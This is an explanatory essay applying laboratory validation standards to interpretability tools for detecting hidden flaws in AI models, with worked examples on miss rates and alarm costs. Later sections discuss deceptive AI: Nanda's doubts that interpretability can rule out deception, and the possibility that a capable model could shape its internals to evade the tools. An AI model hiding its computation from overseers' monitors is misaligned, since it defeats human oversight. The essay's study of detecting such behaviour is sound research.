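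A measurement can predict something accurately and still lack construct validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer might take a low prediction as a sign that an applicant isn't diligent. But people also leave because of poor working conditions or better offers elsewhere, so the system's accuracy doesn't support that conclusion. Labels for latents carry the same risk, since a latent can predict a behaviour well without representing the concept it's labelled with.

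### How thermometers improved without a standard

Scientists managed to validate thermometers without a better instrument to check them against, as the philosopher Hasok Chang shows in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Thermometer makers marked the height of the liquid in freezing water and in boiling water, then divided the space between the marks into equal degrees. This works only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. To check that, they would have had to compare its volume with the true temperature, which they could learn only from a thermometer.

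They made progress in stages. People could already feel large differences in warmth, and the first instruments, which had no numbers, mostly agreed with what they felt. Once people trusted the instruments, they could use them to correct their sense of warmth. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the instrument gives the same reading either way. The instruments also helped show which events happen at a steady temperature. Boiling turned out to be less steady than people had assumed, and in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

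Choosing the liquid was harder. In the 18th century, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated what the temperature should be, such as 50° for equal amounts at 0° and 100°. Mercury came closer to the calculated values than other liquids did. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, and nobody could check that without a reliable thermometer.

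In the 1840s, Victor Regnault tried to avoid such assumptions by asking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at 0° and 100° but diverged at high temperatures. This showed that they couldn't all be right, even though Regnault didn't know the true temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred them, although they could still all have been wrong in the same way. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, didn't propose a definition of temperature independent of any particular substance until 1848.

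Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then correct the original. If they had refused to draw conclusions from thermometers until they had an accurate one, they could not have made it. The process took more than two centuries, which is also a reason for patience.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, applies a test much like Regnault's to instruments that learn from data. She imagines two learned thermometers that both pass the usual tests of predictive accuracy but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. She argues that this is a failure of measurement and not just noise, because the two devices may not be measuring the same quantity. She calls a measurement stable if retrained versions of an instrument give matching readings, even if their internal representations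 differ.

It may be fairer to compare sparse dictionaries by the answers researchers get from them than by the directions of their latents, which is the usual method. Suppose one SAE has a single "Texas" latent, while another, trained with a different seed, has separate latents for Texan cities and Texan politics. Comparing directions might turn up no matching latents. But if researchers use each SAE to decide whether a passage is about Texas, and the answers agree on 990 of 1,000 passages, the measurement is fairly stable. The difference in latents matters only if someone claims that the model itself has one Texas feature, or several.

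### Five tests for an interpretability tool

Most of the requirements for laboratory methods have a rough equivalent in interpretability:

| Requirement | In a laboratory | For an interpretability tool | Is the right answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | No response to other substances | No findings in random models, and no confusion between similar concepts | Partly: a random model has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information from the text |
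| Repeatability | Repeated measurements agree | Tools trained with different seeds agree | Not needed, but agreement doesn't prove accuracy |
| Recovery | The method finds a known amount of an added substance | The tool finds features that researchers planted | Yes for planted features, no for natural ones |
| Detection limit | The smallest amount the method can detect | The rarest or weakest feature the tool can find | Yes in synthetic data, no in ordinary language models |
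| Range | The method works at all the amounts it will meet | The finding holds on new data, languages and models | Yes if people can label the concept |

Tests of specificity and repeatability already exist, and sparse dictionaries have had mixed results on both. *The Dead Salmons* gives a simple example of failed specificity, in which a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe could predict this from the activations. *The Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the model and checking whether the trained model does better. If a probe is right 70% of the time on a trained model and 65% on the copies, for example, only the extra five points are evidence of something learned. For probing, this check removed some false discoveries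 and made the remaining effects much smaller, though the paper calls it a very low bar.

The European Medicines Agency's guideline has a stricter test of specificity, in which the laboratory also tries the method on substances with a similar structure. For a latent or a neuron, this means testing similar concepts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron determines whether the Spanish translation is masculine. It might represent the profession, which would mean that the model is biased, or it might represent only that the person is male. More sentences about male doctors would fit both labels, so finding the right one requires sentences about female doctors and male teachers.

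A chemist tests recovery by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking how much the reading rises. If she adds 10 milligrams and the reading rises by 9.5, the recovery is 95%. Researchers have tested interpretability tools in a similar way, using synthetic data, hand-set weights and, in the auditing game, an objective they trained into a language model. Synthetic data can contain thousands of known features, so researchers can calculate a precise recovery rate, but it leaves out most of what makes a language model complicated. A trained-in objective is more realistic, but each one takes much more work and provides only one test case.

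The detection limit has received less attention. Chemists often estimate it by measuring samples that contain none of the substance and adding two or three standard deviations to the average reading. Suppose a tool scores models for suspicious activity, and harmless models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Using three standard deviations, the limit is 3.5. Researchers could then train models with weaker and weaker versions of a flaw and record the weakest version that still raises a model's score above 3.5.

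A sparse dictionary may also miss features because they are rare. A feature active on one token in a million appears only about 100 times in 100 million tokens of the dictionary's training data. On synthetic data, SAEs recovered mainly the common features. Nobody knows how many rare features an ordinary language model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them a dictionary has missed.

Range is easier to test because researchers can collect new data. A method for measuring the amount of drug in a product typically has to work from 80% to 120% of the amount on the label, since a batch could contain a little too much or too little. Similarly, an interpretability finding has to hold on whatever inputs the claim covers. Lee and colleagues mention a supposed refusal feature that researchers identified using conversations but that didn't carry over when the same model processed ordinary web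 text. That finding might still be good enough for a claim about conversations.

Laboratories also have to repeat some of the validation when they change a method. Language models change often, and an SAE trained on one version may reconstruct the next version's activations less accurately. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers trained an SAE on one snapshot and used it on others, which would call for a new check.

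If one method isn't specific enough, the guideline recommends combining it with others. The best comparison is with a method that works on a different principle, so a difference-in-means direction is a better check on an SAE than a second SAE. Mukundan and colleagues similarly warn that, in social measurement, several indicators may agree only because they share a bias.

### What different claims demand

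A tool can pass enough of these tests for one claim and too few for another. Roughly from the least demanding to the most, researchers might claim that:

1. a model represents something, such as the state of Texas;
2. the representation causes a certain output on one prompt;
3. it has that effect generally, across the prompts where one would expect it;
4. the model contains nothing of a certain kind, such as a mechanism for deceiving users;
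5. an account of the model is complete.

To show that a model represents something, researchers mainly have to rule out that they would get the same reading from a random model or from a similar concept. The tool can miss things elsewhere in the model without affecting the claim.

A claim about what causes an output also needs an experiment on the original model, with a control such as a random direction of the same length. Unexplained error still does little harm, because the original model runs all of its computation, including whatever the tool missed.

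General claims depend on how researchers choose their prompts. If they select prompts at random and an effect appears on 45 of 50, they can estimate how common it is. If they report only prompts on which the tool gave a clear result, unexplained error can mislead them, because the model may work differently on the prompts where the tool failed. Anthropic's researchers say they selected prompts this way in their case studies.

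What a tool misses matters more when the claim is that a mechanism is absent. One success can show that a mechanism exists, even if the tool has missed many others. But a search that finds nothing is informative only if the tool would probably have found the mechanism had it been there. The mechanism could be in anything the tool leaves unexplained. Even a low average error gives little reassurance, because averages hide rare failures.

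A laboratory has to know its test's detection limit before it can report that an impurity is below a certain level. The equivalent for an interpretability tool is its miss rate, and showing that this rate is very low takes many tests. Suppose a tool finds all of 30 planted flaws. A tool that misses 10% of flaws would still have a 4% chance of doing this, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. The result rules out miss rates much above 10%, but not lower ones. To rule out a miss rate of 0.1% with similar confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 planted flaws and no misses.

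A claim of completeness means that nothing important is missing. Researchers can't test it by planting one kind of flaw, because the claim also covers kinds nobody has thought of.

The order isn't strict, since a narrow claim of absence can be easy to establish. For example, researchers can check directly that a particular latent is inactive on a particular prompt. Claims of absence are hard to establish when they cover a whole model and every input it might receive.

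### Why interpretability may not rule out deception

Some of the strongest hopes for interpretability involve showing that something is absent from a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically and to determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. He presents this as something better tools might do, not something current tools can do.

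Neel Nanda disagrees in his 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because he thought a deceptive model could easily fake what it writes but not its internal computation. He now thinks he was holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect any current line of research to provide that for a superintelligent system.

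His reasons include the errors of SAEs and transcoders, and a "long tail" of messy, half-learned rules that may never have a tidy description. He also asks how much of a model we would have to understand to be sure it contains no mechanism for deception, and whether 99% or even 99.99% would be enough. He is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model *is* misaligned, but thinks that failing to show this would be only weak evidence that the model is aligned.

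One commenter answered that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deceptive mechanism hidden there. They would no longer have to prove that the original model was safe, because they wouldn't use it. They could use the understood part to automate research or oversee other models.

A second commenter agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda thought the plan would also need a stricter definition of "understand". An SAE's reconstruction of an activation includes the exact strength of every latent, and those numbers could contain information missing from the labels. The labels may also be slightly wrong. A replacement built from such latents could therefore reproduce a deceptive mechanism even though every part of it seemed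 to have an innocent explanation.

Nanda still wants researchers to use interpretability alongside other safeguards. Probes take little compute to run, so they could screen a model's activity and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check. He also thinks a weak tool is worth having if its mistakes differ from those of the other tools.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 5% of a developer's models have a hidden flaw. A tool raises an alarm for 60% of the flawed models and also, by mistake, for 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed, and the tool flags 30 of them and misses 20. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound models and clears 855. The probability that a model is flawed is then:

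after an alarm: 30 / (30 + 95) = 24%
after no alarm: 20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

An alarm makes a flaw almost five times as likely, though the model is still probably sound. If there is no alarm, the probability of a flaw only falls from 5% to 2.3%. The tool is therefore much better for deciding where to look for flaws than for declaring a model safe.

Whether the tool is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose releasing a flawed model costs 10, and an investigation that settles the matter costs 1. The units are arbitrary, and a flawed model costs nothing more once an investigation has found the flaw. If the developer releases every model without checking, the expected loss per model is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If it investigates only after an alarm, it investigates 12.5% of the models and releases the 2% that are flawed but gave no alarm:

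0.125 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.325

The tool reduces the expected loss by about a third, even though three out of four alarms are false. If the false alarm rate were 40% instead of 10%, the developer would investigate 41% of its models, and the expected loss would be

0.41 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.61

This is worse than having no tool. The break-even point is a false alarm rate of about 28%. A high false alarm rate does the most harm when nobody has measured it, because a developer that knew the rate was 40% could avoid the extra loss by ignoring the alarms. Each alarm would raise the probability of a flaw only to about 7%, and at these costs an investigation is worthwhile only above 10%.

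Higher stakes can also make the tool inadequate. With the original false alarm rate of 10%, the expected losses are:

| Cost of releasing a flawed model | Release every model | Investigate every model | Investigate only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.725 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 2.125 |

The tool is worth using only when a flawed release costs between about 4 and 44 times as much as an investigation. If it costs 3 times as much, the false alarms cost more than the tool saves. If it costs 100 times as much, the developer should investigate every model, because even a model the tool doesn't flag has a 2.3% chance of being flawed, which is too high to accept. To justify skipping the unflagged models at that cost, the tool would have to catch about 83% of flawed models instead of 60%.

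A second tool helps if it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, its mistakes are independent of the first tool's, and the developer investigates whenever either raises an alarm. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of flawed models, and the expected loss at a cost of 10 falls from 0.325 to about 0.30. If the second tool catches exactly the same flawed models as the first but has its own false alarms, the loss rises to about 0.41. This supports Nanda's view that a new tool should make different mistakes from existing tools.

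The calculation also assumes that an investigation can settle the matter. For a flaw such as deception, the investigation would probably have to catch the model misbehaving. One commenter on Nanda's post doubts that evidence from a model's internals alone would convince other people that the model was deceptive.

### Can interpretability borrow these standards?

Interpretability researchers don't know whether a model has a definite list of features, so it might make no sense to ask how accurately a tool measures them. A chemist testing for an impurity doesn't have this problem, because the impurity is known to be a real substance.

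The history of the thermometer is a partial answer, since scientists improved thermometers before they could define temperature well. Biomarker researchers face a milder form of the problem when they have no pure sample of the natural substance. They don't claim absolute accuracy, but they can dilute a patient's sample and check whether the readings fall in proportion. If the full-strength sample reads 80, the half-strength one should read 40 and the quarter-strength one 20. Readings of 80, 55 and 41 would show that something was interfering with the method, even if nobody knew the true amount. Interpretability researchers could similarly train several models on different amounts of data that teaches a flaw. A good tool's readings should fall as the flaw gets weaker, though not necessarily in proportion.

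But a model's features may not form a single list in the way that temperature turned out to be a single quantity. *The Dead Salmons* argues that many questions in interpretability have no unique answer, because several incompatible explanations can fit everything researchers observe. Mukundan and colleagues point out that more observations of the same kind can't settle such a question. Settling it takes a different kind of evidence, or an assumption that researchers can justify. The objection is therefore strongest against claims about a model's true units, and much weaker against claims about how an intervention changes the model's output.

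Another objection is that a tool can be useful without accurately describing the model. This matters for the pragmatic approach, which Nanda (2025) defended in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Suppose the flawed models all learned their flaw from badly formatted documents, and a tool detects them only by a trace the formatting left in their activations. The tool would reduce the developer's losses as much as one that detected the flaw itself, but it might stop working without warning if the developer cleaned up the formatting.

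Success in making decisions therefore justifies using the tool for similar decisions, but not believing its description of the model. *The Dead Salmons* narrows this gap with a pragmatic view that judges explanations by whether they help to predict and control a model in new situations. The formatting detector would fail that test on models with clean data. Mukundan and colleagues propose a practical way to keep uses and claims separate for AI systems that make judgments about people, and it would suit interpretability too. An institution would write a "Validity Case" that states the exact claim, the evidence for it and the permitted uses. It would also state what the institution would do if the evidence failed, such as narrowing those uses or reconsidering past decisions.

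The hardest objection to answer is that a figure such as "catches 60% of flawed models" would, in practice, come from tests on flaws that researchers had planted. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) accepts validation under simulated conditions as well as real ones, but a simulation helps only if it resembles the real case.

Suppose a tool catches 12 out of 20 planted flaws. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 36% to 81%. Even at 36%, the expected loss in the original example would be about 0.43, which is still lower than the 0.5 expected without the tool. But the interval reflects only chance variation in which planted flaws the researchers tried, not the possibility that natural flaws are harder to find. If the tool caught fewer than about 21% of natural flaws, using it would raise the expected loss above 0.5.

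Researchers can reduce this risk by varying the flaws. For methods that identify a substance by comparing it with a library, the European Medicines Agency calls for tests on samples that aren't in the library. Similarly, one team could adjust a tool using some kinds of flaw, and a second team could plant other kinds by different means and test the tool on those. This would show whether the tool can find flaws it wasn't adjusted for, although people would still have designed every flaw.

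Planted flaws can also distort comparisons between tools. A commenter on Nanda's post notes that companies train commercial models heavily to seem friendly, while the models in research studies get much less of that training. Asking a model whether it has hidden goals may therefore work better in a study than on a commercial model. If so, tests on planted flaws would overstate how well behavioural methods work compared with methods that examine activations.

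The error could instead make interpretability tools look better than they are. Nanda warns that a capable model might learn to arrange its internal computation so that researchers' tools can't read it. A detection rate measured on models that hadn't learned to do this would then be too high for that model. Tests for impurities in medicine don't have this problem, because an impurity doesn't change in response to the test.
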